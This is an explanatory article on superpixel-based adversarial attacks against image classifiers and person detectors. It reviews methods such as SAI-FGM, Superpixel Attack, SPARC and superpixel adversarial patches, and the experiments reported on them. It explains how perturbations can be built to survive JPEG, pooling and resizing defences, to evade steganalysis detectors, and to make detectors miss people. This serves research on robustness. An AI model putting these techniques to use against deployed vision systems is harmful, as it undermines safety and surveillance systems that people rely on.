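# Superpixel-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and what they show about the regions models depend on

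## Adversarial perturbations, superpixels, and three ways to combine them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of labels. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the picture, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier pick a wrong label. Most attacks choose the change separately for every pixel, but some work with superpixels. A superpixel is a connected group of pixels of similar colour, such as a stretch of sky or the dark part of a dog's ear, which an algorithm computes from the image alone.

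Grouping pixels is practical because it leaves the attacker far fewer choices. It also tends to produce changes that cover only part of the picture, and that part can seem to show what the classifier uses. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Attack*, call their perturbations interpretable to some extent. Ho, Nguyen and Le claim high interpretability for the perturbations from *SPARC*, an attack from April 2026.

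This reading conflates two properties of a region. A classifier depends on a region if its prediction on the unaltered image is based on what the region shows. A region is susceptible if a small, well-chosen change inside it can alter the prediction. A successful attack shows that a region is susceptible, but showing that the classifier depends on it takes a further argument.

### Classifiers, perturbations and norms

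A colour image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Attacks are usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. The input size is typically 224 × 224 pixels, so each image has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 numbers. The classifier f turns these numbers into 1,000 class scores and predicts the label with the highest score.

A perturbation, written δ, is a second list of the same length. The attacker adds it to the image x, so that the classifier receives x + δ, and clips any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. Something has to limit δ, since otherwise the attacker could simply paste in a photograph of a different animal. The limit is the perturbation budget ε, which caps a norm of δ, a single number for the size of the change. Four norms come up in this literature:

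- ℓ0 counts the entries that change at all. (Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, but everyone calls it one.)
- ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes, ignoring their signs.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

This example uses a grey image with only four pixels. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so we count changes in those levels.

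| Change to the four pixels | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4, −4, 0, +2 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| +5, +5, 0, 0 | 2 | 10 | 7.1 | 5 |
| +10, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Dividing every value outside the ℓ0 column by 255 converts the table to the scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 4/255, or about 0.016, means each colour value can change by at most four levels out of 255, so a stored value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. The top row of the table is within this budget and the other two are not, although all three have the same ℓ1 norm.

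For colour images, ℓ0 can mean the number of changed pixels or the number of changed colour values. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) note in *Sparse-RS* that these two counts define different problems whose results are not directly comparable.

The choice of norm matters a good deal when pixels change in groups. Suppose all n pixels of a grey segment change by the same amount c. The ℓ∞ norm is c, whatever the segment's size. The ℓ1 norm is n × c and the ℓ2 norm is √n × c, so making the segment four times as large doubles the ℓ2 norm and quadruples the ℓ1 norm. An ℓ∞ limit therefore gives an attacker no reason to leave any pixel unchanged. Changing all 150,528 values by four levels stays within ε = 4/255 and gives an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1. If an attack with an ℓ∞ limit leaves most of the image unchanged, its designers added that restriction deliberately.

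### What the attacker can see, and what counts as success

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the model's error grows as each input value rises. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, and each image sent to the model counts as one query. Dai and colleagues point out that online services often limit queries by time or price, which is why black-box papers report how many queries an attack takes. Croce and colleagues distinguish attackers who can read all the class scores from those who get only the winning label. The black-box attacks in this section all read scores.

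Another option is to attack a substitute model and hope the result works on the real one. Dai and colleagues call this "grey-box" because it takes some knowledge of the training data. The term is best avoided, because Ho and colleagues use it differently, for an attacker who has the model but does not know how the system transforms input images.

The main reason to group pixels is to reduce the number of queries an attack needs. An attacker without access to gradients can estimate them by nudging each value up and down and reading the scores, as in an early black-box attack called ZOO. That takes two queries per value, or 301,056 queries for one full estimate on a 224 × 224 image. A later method, which Dai and colleagues trace to Ilyas and colleagues, nudges all the pixels in a square tile together. With tiles of 16 × 16 pixels, the image has 196 tiles and 588 values to estimate, so a full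 estimate takes 1,176 queries. Superpixels can serve as tiles too, with edges that follow the contours in the image.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any label other than the correct one, y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a specific wrong label, t, that the attacker chose in advance, which is much harder when there are 1,000 labels. Attackers without a target often track the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The attack has succeeded once the margin falls below zero. For example, if the model scores the correct label "dog" at 0.7 and the runner-up "wolf" at 0.2, the margin is 0.5.

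Papers measure an attack's success in two ways. Ho and colleagues start from 1,000 images that the model classifies correctly and report the share that the attack flips. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of all images that are misclassified after the attack, which includes the model's ordinary mistakes. If a model classifies 760 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack flips 380 of those, the success rate is 50% by the first method and 62% by the second. An attack that does nothing would score 24% by the second method. Croce and colleagues use both measures, calling the first "success rate" and the second "robust error". Not every paper makes this distinction, and percentages from different superpixel papers often can't be compared directly.

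### Attacks on single pixels

The usual starting point of the story is 2013, when, as *FastJSMA* (2025) recounts, Szegedy and colleagues found that imperceptible perturbations could push deep networks into wrong predictions. Goodfellow and colleagues followed in 2014 with the Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM, which needs a single gradient computation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the image. The formula moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* describes it as the linearised version of the attacker's problem of finding the highest loss within the budget.

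On the four-pixel image, suppose the gradient is (0.3, −0.1, 0.02, 0.5). With a budget of four levels, FGSM changes the pixels by +4, −4, +4 and +4. If the loss were linear, it would rise by ε × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.5), or 0.92ε. Each pixel adds a little, and a real image has 150,528 values, which is roughly why changes nobody can see are enough. The third pixel hardly affects the loss but still changes by the full four levels, so the size of an FGSM perturbation at a given place doesn't indicate how much that place matters.

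The loss is not linear, so one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes many small steps instead. It recomputes the gradient for each step, then pulls δ back inside the budget. *Salient Feature Extractor for Adversarial Defense on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) rates PGD stronger than earlier iterative methods. FGSM and PGD are both pixel-level attacks, meaning they can change each pixel and colour channel differently.

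Newer classifiers are still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) tested a white-box targeted attack called RisingAttacK on four pretrained ImageNet models, two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They used 1,000 images that all four models classify correctly and chose the target labels at random. With 60 optimisation steps and a single target label, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of attempts against ResNet-50, 100% against DenseNet-121, 93.9% against ViT-B and 97.9% against DeiT-B. Over the successful attempts, the largest change to any colour value averaged between 0.0052 and 0.0085, depending on the model, which is 1.3 to 2.2 levels out of 255.

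QuadAttacK, an older method that Paniagua and colleagues ran for comparison with the same 60 steps, succeeded on at least 99.9% of attempts against each of the four models, also with changes of about two levels. The lower figure for ViT-B therefore does not show that this transformer is harder to attack.

Pixel-level attacks almost always succeed against an ordinary classifier whose gradients are available. Restricting changes to superpixels gives the attacker fewer options, so it can hardly raise the success rate. Any advantages must be in other areas, such as the number of queries, how visible the change is, or whether it survives when a defender compresses or smooths the image.

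### How an algorithm cuts an image into superpixels

The most used superpixel algorithm is SLIC, short for simple linear iterative clustering. Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2010), in *SLIC Superpixels*, describe it as local clustering in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position. The colours come from CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness (l) and two for hue (a and b), in which distances match perceived differences better than they do in red, green and blue. The procedure goes like this:

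1. Convert the image to CIELAB, so that each pixel becomes five numbers: l, a, b and its two coordinates.
2. Place K seeds on a regular grid. With N pixels, the spacing between seeds is S = √(N/K). For a 224 × 224 image and K = 196, S is 16 pixels.
3. Compare each pixel with the seeds near it and assign it to the closest. SLIC searches only a window of 2S × 2S pixels around each seed, which keeps it fast.
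4. Move each seed to the average colour and average position of its pixels.
5. Repeat the assignment and the averaging until the groups settle.
6. Merge stray fragments into a neighbouring group, so that every superpixel is one connected piece.

Everything hangs on what "closest" means in the third step. Oe and colleagues write the distance between two points as

distance = colour difference + α × position difference

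where both differences are ordinary straight-line distances, one in l, a and b, the other in the image plane. The weight α settles how the two trade off. Say a pixel lies between seeds A and B, and measure position in units of the seed spacing. The pixel is nearer to A (0.4 against 0.6) but looks more like B (a colour difference of 4, against 20 from A). With α = 10 the distances are 24 to A and 10 to B, so the pixel joins B and the border follows the colours. With α = 1,000 they are 420 and 604, the pixel joins A, and colour has practically no say. Oe and colleagues, who use α = 10 for their attack, found that at α = 1,000 SLIC returns plain equal squares.

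SLIC lets users set the number of superpixels and their compactness, as *Superpixels and Polygons* (2017) notes. It may return a different number of superpixels from the one requested. *SMP Attack* (2025) uses SLIC to divide images into patches at several sizes.

QuickShift, which Ho and colleagues use, links each pixel to the nearest pixel in a denser neighbourhood of colour and position, forming chains that lead towards local peaks of density. It then cuts every link longer than a threshold and treats each remaining tree of pixels as a superpixel. The user controls the coarseness through this threshold and does not set the number of segments.

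Neither algorithm ever consults the classifier. The borders reflect the colours in the photograph, and two completely different models get the same segments.

### Three jobs for a superpixel

The term "superpixel-based attack" covers procedures that have rather little in common, because superpixels can be used in three separate ways. We can treat the left two pixels of the earlier four-pixel image as one segment and the right two as another.

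One way to use superpixels is to apply the same change to every pixel in a segment. For four pixels split into two equal segments, the perturbation must then have the form (a, a, b, b), so the attacker chooses two numbers instead of four. On a real image with 196 segments, this reduces the number of choices from 150,528 to 588.

A segment can also limit which pixels the attacker may change. If the attacker may alter only the left segment, the perturbation is (a, b, 0, 0). Each pixel inside the segment can change by a different amount.

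The segment can also be a search step. The attacker starts from, say, (+4, +4, +4, +4), flips the sign on the left segment to get (−4, −4, +4, +4), sends the perturbed image to the model, and keeps the flip if the loss rises. If later rounds use smaller segments, the final perturbation can differ from pixel to pixel and cover the whole image, and it need not contain any superpixel shapes.

Of these uses of superpixels, only defining a permitted area forces the perturbation to concentrate anywhere. A person or a scoring rule has to choose that area, so where the perturbation concentrates depends partly on how they choose it.

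*Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2020) applies the same change to every pixel in a superpixel and alters only salient regions. Oe and colleagues classify it as a white-box attack. Its perturbation budget appears to be an ℓ∞ cap, since a student's slides on the paper (이, same title) list perturbation scales of 4, 8 and 16, presumably in brightness levels. Superpixel Attack uses segments as search steps. SPARC uses segments in all three ways, ranking them, applying a uniform change to the top ones, and working through those in small batches.

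Ho and colleagues list Saliency Attack among superpixel attacks, but unlike the others, it computes no superpixels. A separate network detects the most eye-catching object in a photograph, and the attack changes only that area, searching it in square blocks. It belongs in the comparison because it is relevant to the same question about concentrated perturbations, but it can't be evidence for or against superpixels.

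| Attack | Job of the superpixel | Access | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Shared change (a separate mask sets the permitted area) | White-box | Probably ℓ∞ |
| Saliency Attack, Dai and colleagues | None (a detected object is the permitted area, square blocks are the search steps) | Black-box | ℓ∞ |
| Superpixel Attack, Oe and colleagues | Search step | Black-box | ℓ∞, with ε = 4/255 |
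| SPARC, Ho and colleagues | Shared change, permitted area and search step | Black-box | ℓ1, then ℓ2 |

Sparse-pixel attacks and adversarial patches also change only part of an image, but neither takes its shape from the image's contents. Sparse-pixel attacks limit the ℓ0 norm, so the attacker may change only k pixels but may give them any colour. Croce and colleagues changed 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or 0.1%, with at most 10,000 queries per image, and raised the error of a VGG-16 network to 98.2% and that of a ResNet-50 to 95.8%. The 50 pixels can lie anywhere and show up as bright specks. An adversarial patch is a small block, 20 × 20 pixels in one of their tests, which the attacker fills with an arbitrary, visible pattern.

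Superpixel attacks mostly do the opposite, changing many pixels by a small amount each. With 196 segments, an average segment has 256 pixels. Shifting one segment by four levels changes five times as many pixels as the 50-pixel attack, and most people would not see the difference.

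## The same change for a whole segment: what it costs and what it gains

An attacker who has to change every pixel in a segment by the same amount loses some power, and a short calculation shows how much. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by roughly

ΔJ ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at pixel i and δᵢ is the change to that pixel. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as linear close to the original image. For simplicity, we assume a single colour channel and an ℓ∞ budget of ε.

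A pixel-level attacker gives each δᵢ the sign of gᵢ and the full size ε, as FGSM does, so every term is positive and the loss rises by ε·Σ|gᵢ|. An attacker who applies one shared change c to the whole segment changes the loss by c·Σgᵢ, where positive and negative gradients cancel. The best choice is c = ε or c = −ε, whichever matches the sign of the sum, and it raises the loss by ε·|Σgᵢ|.

| Gradients in a four-pixel segment | Free changes | One shared change | Share of the gain kept |
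|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −2, 1, −1 | 7ε | 1ε | 14% |
| 3, 2, 2, −1 | 8ε | 6ε | 75% |

Sharing one change across a segment reduces the attack's gain only at pixels whose gradients have the opposite sign to the segment's sum. Each of these pixels reduces the gain by twice what it could have contributed, because the attack forgoes that contribution and also pushes the pixel the wrong way. In the bottom row, one pixel with a gradient of −1 accounts for the full difference of 2ε. If all four gradients had the same sign, the shared change would gain as much as separate changes.

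The results are similar under an ℓ2 budget. The best free perturbation is proportional to the gradient and gains ε·√(Σgᵢ²), while a shared change gains ε·|Σgᵢ|/√n. For the two segments in the table, the shared change achieves 13% and 71% of the free perturbation's gain.

Suppose, pessimistically, that every gradient in a segment has magnitude 1 and a random, independent sign. The sum of n such gradients typically has a magnitude of about 0.8√n, while their magnitudes add up to n. An attacker who applies the same change to the whole segment therefore keeps about 0.8/√n of the gain from changing each pixel separately, which is 20% for 16 pixels and 5% for 256. Larger segments lose more of the gain unless neighbouring gradients tend to have the same sign.

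How much gain the attacker loses also depends on where the segment borders run. If the gradients from the table's first row are arranged in a square, with 3 and −2 on top and 1 and −1 below, two segments could be either the rows or the columns. The rows sum to 1 and 0, for a gain of 1ε. The columns sum to 4 and −3, for a gain of 7ε, the same as with no restriction. The ideal borders would separate positive gradients from negative ones. SLIC's borders follow colour, which helps the attacker only if pixels of similar colour tend to have similar gradients. Oe and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that they do, since their black-box search succeeded more often when it changed compact areas of low colour variance.

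### Fewer choices

Some image classifiers take inputs of 299 × 299 pixels, so an attacker who changes each pixel separately has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers to choose. Dividing the image into 200 segments, with one shared change per colour channel in each, reduces this to 600. The average segment has 447 pixels. If the gradient signs within a segment were as random as coin tosses, the attacker would keep about 4% of the first-order gain from changing each pixel separately.

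A white-box attacker gains little from the shorter list, since one backward pass through the network yields all 268,203 derivatives at once. Dong and colleagues give another reason for white-box attacks to use segments. Natural images are locally smooth, meaning that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, whereas pixel-level perturbations are noisy. They argue that a defender can use this mismatch to remove the perturbation by processing the image, or to detect it from the image's statistics. A perturbation that is constant within each segment should be harder to remove or detect.

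### How the 2020 attack works

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, credit Dong and colleagues with the first use of superpixels to attack a classifier. The attack goes by the name SAI-FGM, and a student's slide summary of Dong and colleagues sets out the procedure:

1. Run SLIC on the image. The result is a template, which records the segment that each pixel belongs to.
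2. Merge neighbouring segments that look alike, so that large smooth areas become single segments.
3. Create a noise vector with one entry per segment.
4. Copy each entry to all the pixels of its segment, which turns the vector into a full-size perturbation.
5. Set the perturbation to zero outside a mask of the salient region, scale it to the budget and add it to the image.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise vector, update the vector, and go back to the fourth step.

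The obvious alternative to the last step is to compute ordinary pixel gradients and then combine them within each segment. According to the slides, Dong and colleagues tried both the average and the maximum, and both worked less well.

By the chain rule, the gradient for a segment's entry is the sum of its pixels' gradients, counting only pixels that the mask leaves in place. The maximum fails because it can have the wrong sign. In a segment with gradients 3, −1, −1, −1, −1 and −1, the maximum is positive, but the sum is −2, so the right move is down. The average always has the same sign as the sum, but a plain average ignores the mask. It also gives a segment of 50 pixels as much weight as one of 500, though the larger segment has far more influence on the loss, which is presumably why the average does worse.

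### Class activation maps

The mask in the fifth step comes from a class activation map, which shows roughly which parts of an image raise a network's score for a given class.

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, small grids of numbers each showing how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. In networks suited to this method, the last stage averages each feature map over all positions and computes the class score as a weighted sum of those averages. Averaging discards the positions, but taking the weighted sum separately at each position, without averaging, recovers them.

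In a simple example, a network has only two feature maps, each on a 2 × 2 grid. The class "dog" has weight 2 for the first map and −1 for the second.

| Position | First feature map | Second feature map | Class activation for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two feature maps average 2 and 1.5, so the score is 2 × 2 − 1.5 = 2.5. The average of the last column is also 2.5, so the class activation map divides the score exactly among the positions, apart from any constant term the network adds. A threshold of 3 would turn the map into a mask that keeps the left half of the image and removes the right half.

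The map is coarse. *SWAG* notes that methods of this kind all work from the final convolutional layer, whose grid may be only 14 × 14. On a 224 × 224 image, each cell in that grid corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels, but its value depends on a much larger area because every convolution mixes in information from neighbouring positions. The mask is therefore a blob around the object, and its outline can cut through segments. Unlike the segments, the mask comes from a classifier, so SAI-FGM uses the model's own internal evidence to decide where to put the perturbation.

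### What the restriction does to the success rate

Dong and colleagues compared their attack with pixel-level attacks on ImageNet. According to the slides, the pixel-level method did better with a single gradient step. The first-order calculation predicts this result, since it describes a single step.

The difference practically vanished when the attacks took many steps. I-FGM, the pixel-level baseline, repeats the gradient step in small increments. Both it and SAI-FGM had white-box success rates of nearly 100%, and the same was true when both used momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction. *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) explains that momentum steadies the gradient's direction and helps the attack escape local maxima.

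The restriction may still weaken the attack. When both attacks succeed close to 100% of the time, the success rate can't show how much further one of them could have raised the loss. Pixel-level attacks on ordinary classifiers can succeed with very small changes. Those that Paniagua and colleagues ran needed changes of only about two levels, while the perturbation scales in the slides go up to 16. On the linear approximation, the restriction could remove six-sevenths of the increase in loss per level, and a 16-level attack would still match an unrestricted attack of about two levels. The models in the two papers differ, so this is only a rough guide to how a heavily restricted attack can still succeed almost every time. A comparison at very small budgets, where pixel-level attacks begin to fail, would better show how much the restriction weakens the attack.

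Dong and colleagues also tested whether the perturbations transfer to models other than the one attacked. According to the slides, SAI-FGM did better than the baseline in most of these black-box comparisons. The first-order calculation doesn't predict this, because it concerns only the model that supplies the gradients. A plausible explanation is that fine pixel noise fits the details of a single network, while a coarse change affects features that several networks share.

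### Noise on the object and noise on the background

The decision to use a mask is based on a separate experiment. Dong and colleagues split an adversarial perturbation into foreground and background parts of equal size, and found that noise on the foreground object helped the attack more than noise on the background.

The equal sizes are important. A background usually has more pixels than the object in front of it, and under an ℓ∞ budget every extra pixel adds a little to the loss. With equal areas, the first-order gain of each part is ε times the sum of the gradient magnitudes inside it, so the experiment essentially compares the average gradient magnitude on the object with that on the background. The result means that the object was more susceptible, pixel for pixel. (Whether the classifier also depends more on the object is a further question, which needs evidence of another kind.)

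Background pixels can still help the attacker even if they are less useful than object pixels. If the gradients on the background are half as large on average and the background has three times the area of the object, perturbing the whole background gives 1.5 times as much first-order gain as perturbing the whole object. An attacker who only wanted the highest loss would perturb both. Masking makes sense if the attacker also wants to leave much of the image untouched.

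Dong and colleagues' second argument for leaving the background alone, according to the slides, is based on texture. Objects tend to have more texture than backgrounds, and texture hides small changes from a statistical detector. A slight change to a clear sky is therefore easier to detect than the same change to fur.

For a human observer the advice may be the reverse. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes an attack that allows significantly more noise in the background than in the foreground, on the grounds that people look at the foreground and find visible changes there more suspicious. The other paper deals with small changes and software detectors, while this one deals with changes that people may see, so the two don't really contradict each other. Together they show that whether to put the noise on the object depends on who or what is checking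 the image.

### Why a uniform change survives processing

Many simple defences preprocess the image to try to remove any perturbation, and several do this by averaging neighbouring pixels. Averaging cancels noise that alternates between +8 and −8 from pixel to pixel, but leaves a uniform shift of +8 unchanged.

Other operations behave the same way as averaging. Pooling replaces a small window of pixels with a single value, which can be either their average or their maximum. The table below shows the result of pooling a flat grey area of brightness 100 with a 2 × 2 pixel window.

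| Perturbation | Average pooling | Maximum pooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Chequerboard of +8 and −8 | 100 | 108 |
| Uniform +8 | 108 | 108 |
| Uniform −8 | 92 | 92 |

Maximum pooling turns the chequerboard into a uniform brightening of the whole area. A uniform shift keeps its sign and size under both average and maximum pooling, because adding the same number to every pixel in a window changes the average and the maximum by exactly that number. This holds for any photograph, not only for flat grey areas. The exceptions are windows that straddle the border between two segments, where pooling mixes two different shifts.

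Averaging also weakens real pixel-level noise, although it is less regular than a chequerboard. If every pixel independently gets +8 or −8 at random, the average over a 5 × 5-pixel window has a typical size of 8/5 = 1.6, whereas a uniform shift of 8 would still average 8.

JPEG compression has a similar effect for a different reason. *Segue* (2023) describes how JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, converts each block into frequency components and discards some of the less important ones. JPEG degrades the high frequencies most, which represent rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. A uniform shift across a whole block changes only its constant component, the average brightness, which JPEG keeps fairly accurately.

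*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) tested whether JPEG defeats attacks merely by disturbing the image, which would make the shape of the perturbation irrelevant. The test added noise with the same overall statistics as JPEG's changes, but without the same arrangement across the image. The images remained adversarial, and the average probability of the original label fell even lower. JPEG therefore helps because of the particular direction in which it moves the pixels, which fits the idea that it removes part of the perturbation. In the same experiments, JPEG did little against larger perturbations, including pixel-level ones.

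The advantage of a uniform change applies only to operations that combine neighbouring pixels, but rounding acts on each pixel alone. *DMS* (2024) reports that attacks lose much of their effect when a file format can't store fractional pixel values. Segments don't help against this and can make it worse. If an attack adds 0.4 levels to every pixel in a segment, rounding to the nearest whole number restores the original segment exactly.

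### The results under resizing, JPEG and pooling

Dong and colleagues tested SAI-FGM against a range of such defences. They selected 2,000 ImageNet images that the model still classified correctly after processing, so that any misclassifications would come from the attack and not from the processing. The results below come from the slides.

The resizing test shrank each attacked image and then enlarged it to its original size, with scale factors from 1 to 3. The superpixel versions of the attacks succeeded more often than the pixel-level versions at all three perturbation scales.

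The JPEG test varied the quality setting from 95 (light compression) down to 5. Both attacks were highly successful at 95. As the quality fell, the success rate of I-FGM dropped quickly, while that of SAI-FGM stayed high for longer. Below about 25, both attacks became much weaker, though SAI-FGM still had the higher success rate, possibly because heavy compression removes so much detail that even the borders between segments start to blur.

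In the slides' pooling test, with a 5 × 5 pixel window and a perturbation scale of 16, SAI-FGM succeeded on 79.82% of images and I-FGM on 30.38%. These figures are second-hand and come from the largest perturbation scale tested, so they don't establish the typical size of the advantage. The general claim has better support, since Dong and colleagues themselves describe the attack as "significantly more robust" to processing than existing methods.

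These comparisons changed two things at once, because SAI-FGM uses both segments and a mask and I-FGM uses neither. The averaging argument is a good reason to credit the segments for the attack's survival under pooling and resizing, since a mask alone would not stop +8 and −8 from cancelling. Still, the proper control would be a pixel-level attack with the same mask.

The tests are also from 2020 and used the classifiers and defences of that time. The defences listed in the slides are resizing, two forms of JPEG compression, pooling, a smoothing method called total variance minimisation, and reducing the number of brightness levels. All of them process the input and leave the model unchanged, so the results don't show how well SAI-FGM would work against an adversarially trained model.

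### Detection by steganalysis

A defender can try to detect a perturbation and reject the image instead of removing the perturbation. One way to do this uses ideas from steganalysis, which *Natias* (2024) defines as the detection of secret messages hidden in images. Hidden messages and adversarial perturbations are both small changes that disturb the usual statistical relations between neighbouring pixels.

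Shifting every pixel in a segment by the same amount changes few of the differences between adjacent pixels. If the segments are squares of 16 × 16 pixels, each has 480 pairs of adjacent pixels inside it and another 32 that cross a border, counting each border once. The differences within the 480 pairs stay the same, so at most 32 of the 512 differences change, or about 6%. If every pixel instead gets +8 or −8 at random, about half of all the differences change.

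SLIC segments also have an advantage over squares because their borders tend to lie where the colour already changes, which makes a small additional step harder to notice. Merging similar neighbouring segments reduces the number of borders. If four of the squares become one square of 32 × 32 pixels, the share of affected pairs falls to about 3%. However, more pixels then share the same change, so their gradients cancel more.

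The results agree with this reasoning. According to the slides, the steganalysis detector detected SAI-FGM much less often than the pixel-level baseline at every perturbation scale, and merging similar segments lowered the detection rate further. Some of the difference from the baseline may be due to the mask, since leaving part of the image unaltered leaves fewer altered pixels to detect. The effect of merging is clearer evidence that segments help the attack avoid detection.

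A change that is hard for a statistical detector to find may still be visible to people. The eye also blurs fine detail, particularly from a distance, so a chequerboard of +8 and −8 can average out to an even grey, while a uniform shift of 8 leaves a faint patch with an edge. Colour borders in the photograph sometimes disguise that edge.

### Segments that change during training

SAI-FGM computes its segments only once, although well-chosen borders can greatly reduce the disadvantage of applying the same change to a whole segment. Bagley and colleagues developed a method that updates the segments during the attack, but it targets a person detector rather than a classifier. A detector searches a scene for objects, draws a box around each one and gives each box a confidence score for the presence of an object. The attacker's aim is to make the detector miss a person, not to change a label.

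The perturbation here is also different in form, an adversarial patch that a person wears or holds. The superpixels divide the patch rather than the photograph, so their borders follow an image that the attack itself is creating. All the pixels in a superpixel have the same colour. As in SAI-FGM, the idea is that coarse, uniform areas should survive averaging. When the camera is far away, each camera pixel covers several pixels of the patch and averages them.

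Training starts from random noise. In each round, SLIC groups the patch's pixels, and the program pastes the grouped patch into photographs of people with random changes in size, rotation and lighting. It then uses the detector's scores to update the patch. SLIC assigns each pixel to exactly one segment, and this all-or-nothing assignment has no useful gradient. Bagley and colleagues therefore assume that a tiny change in colour moves no pixel to a different segment. Under that assumption, their derivation gives every pixel the average gradient of its segment. In a segment of four pixels with gradients 3, 2, 2 and −1, each pixel would receive 1.5. The borders can still move between rounds because SLIC regroups the updated patch each time.

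Among patches trained with 500 to 4,000 segments, those with fewer than about 1,000 were not effective. Performance rose steeply at around 1,000 segments and didn't improve with more. This suggests that very coarse perturbations may work poorly, although a threshold for a patch on a detector need not apply to a small perturbation on a classifier.

The main measure is average precision, which combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A lower score means a stronger attack. The score without a patch is 100 because Bagley and colleagues used the detector's own output as the correct answer. They trained the patches on the YOLOv2 detector and tested them on seven others. AdvPatch is an earlier pixel-level patch by Thys and colleagues, and SPAP-1 and SPAP-2 are superpixel patches with 4,000 and 3,600 segments.

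| Detector | Random noise | AdvPatch | SPAP-1 | SPAP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (white-box) | 92.2 | 25.0 | 22.2 | 16.3 |
| YOLOv5n | 91.9 | 34.6 | 27.5 | 33.9 |
| YOLOv5s | 93.8 | 33.3 | 37.7 | 44.2 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.7 | 74.1 | 62.4 | 66.5 |
| YOLOv5l | 86.5 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| YOLOv5x | 88.4 | 80.7 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.5 | 72.6 | 68.9 | 71.1 |
| DETR | 77.7 | 51.2 | 48.9 | 50.6 |

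The superpixel patches beat AdvPatch on all of the eight detectors except YOLOv5s, but many of the margins are small. SPAP-1 and SPAP-2 differ only in the number of segments, in a range where that number no longer seemed to matter, but they are six points apart on YOLOv2. If that gap is mostly chance, SPAP-1's lead of less than three points over AdvPatch on the same detector is weak evidence that its patch is better. On YOLOv5x, about half of the drop from 100 comes from covering part of the person with any patch at all, since random noise alone lowers the score to 88.4.

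Two further tests on YOLOv2 bear more directly on the role of the segments. Bagley and colleagues trained a pixel-level control that, like the superpixel patches, had no penalty for colours that are hard to print. It reached only 44.6, a much larger gap from the superpixel patches than AdvPatch showed. They also tried grouping a patch's pixels only after training, which gave 30.6. So it seems to matter that the optimiser works under the restriction from the start. Similarly, SAI-FGM did better with gradients on the noise vector than with pixel gradients combined afterwards.

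For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, at distances of 2 to 9 metres and from various angles. This kept the pose, the lighting and the patch's position the same for every patch. The superpixel patches had a stronger effect than AdvPatch at most distances and angles, but the results were erratic, and all the trained patches tended to weaken as the camera moved away. With real people, SPAP-1 and AdvPatch both failed in most of the trials where the person turned or changed position. They also ran physical tests on detectors not used in training, and state that the results "were not good enough to be reported".

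## Superpixels as the steps of a black-box search

A black-box attacker must query the model for every trial, so trying many pixels together helps it far more than it helped SAI-FGM. Superpixel Attack (Oe et al., 2023) uses segments to decide which pixels to try together, building on earlier attacks that used rectangles.

### Searching with rectangles

These attacks all simplify the problem by setting every value of the perturbation to either +ε or −ε. Moon, An and Song (2019) justify this in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*. If the loss is roughly linear, the best perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget pushes each value to one end of its range. They also ran PGD, which allows any value in between, on an adversarially trained classifier of small images, and most of the values it found were still +ε or −ε.

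The attacker now only has to choose signs, but a 224 × 224 image still allows 2^150,528 sign patterns. Each attack therefore changes the signs in a whole area at once and keeps the changes that raise the loss.

The Parsimonious Attack of Moon and colleagues starts with a perturbation of −ε at every pixel and divides each colour channel into square blocks. In their ImageNet tests, the blocks are 32 pixels wide on a 256 × 256 grid, giving 64 blocks per channel and 192 in all. The attack takes the blocks in batches of 64 and measures how much the loss would rise if each block switched to +ε. It then remeasures the block with the largest gain, because earlier switches may have changed that gain, and switches the block if its gain is still the largest and is positive. A further pass returns blocks to −ε where that now raises the loss. The attack then splits each block into four smaller ones that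 keep its sign, and repeats the search on the finer grid. With ε = 0.05 (about 13 of 255 brightness levels) and at most 10,000 queries, it fooled an Inception v3 network on 98.5% of the images the network had classified correctly, using 722 queries on average. PGD, which has access to the gradients, reached 99.9%.

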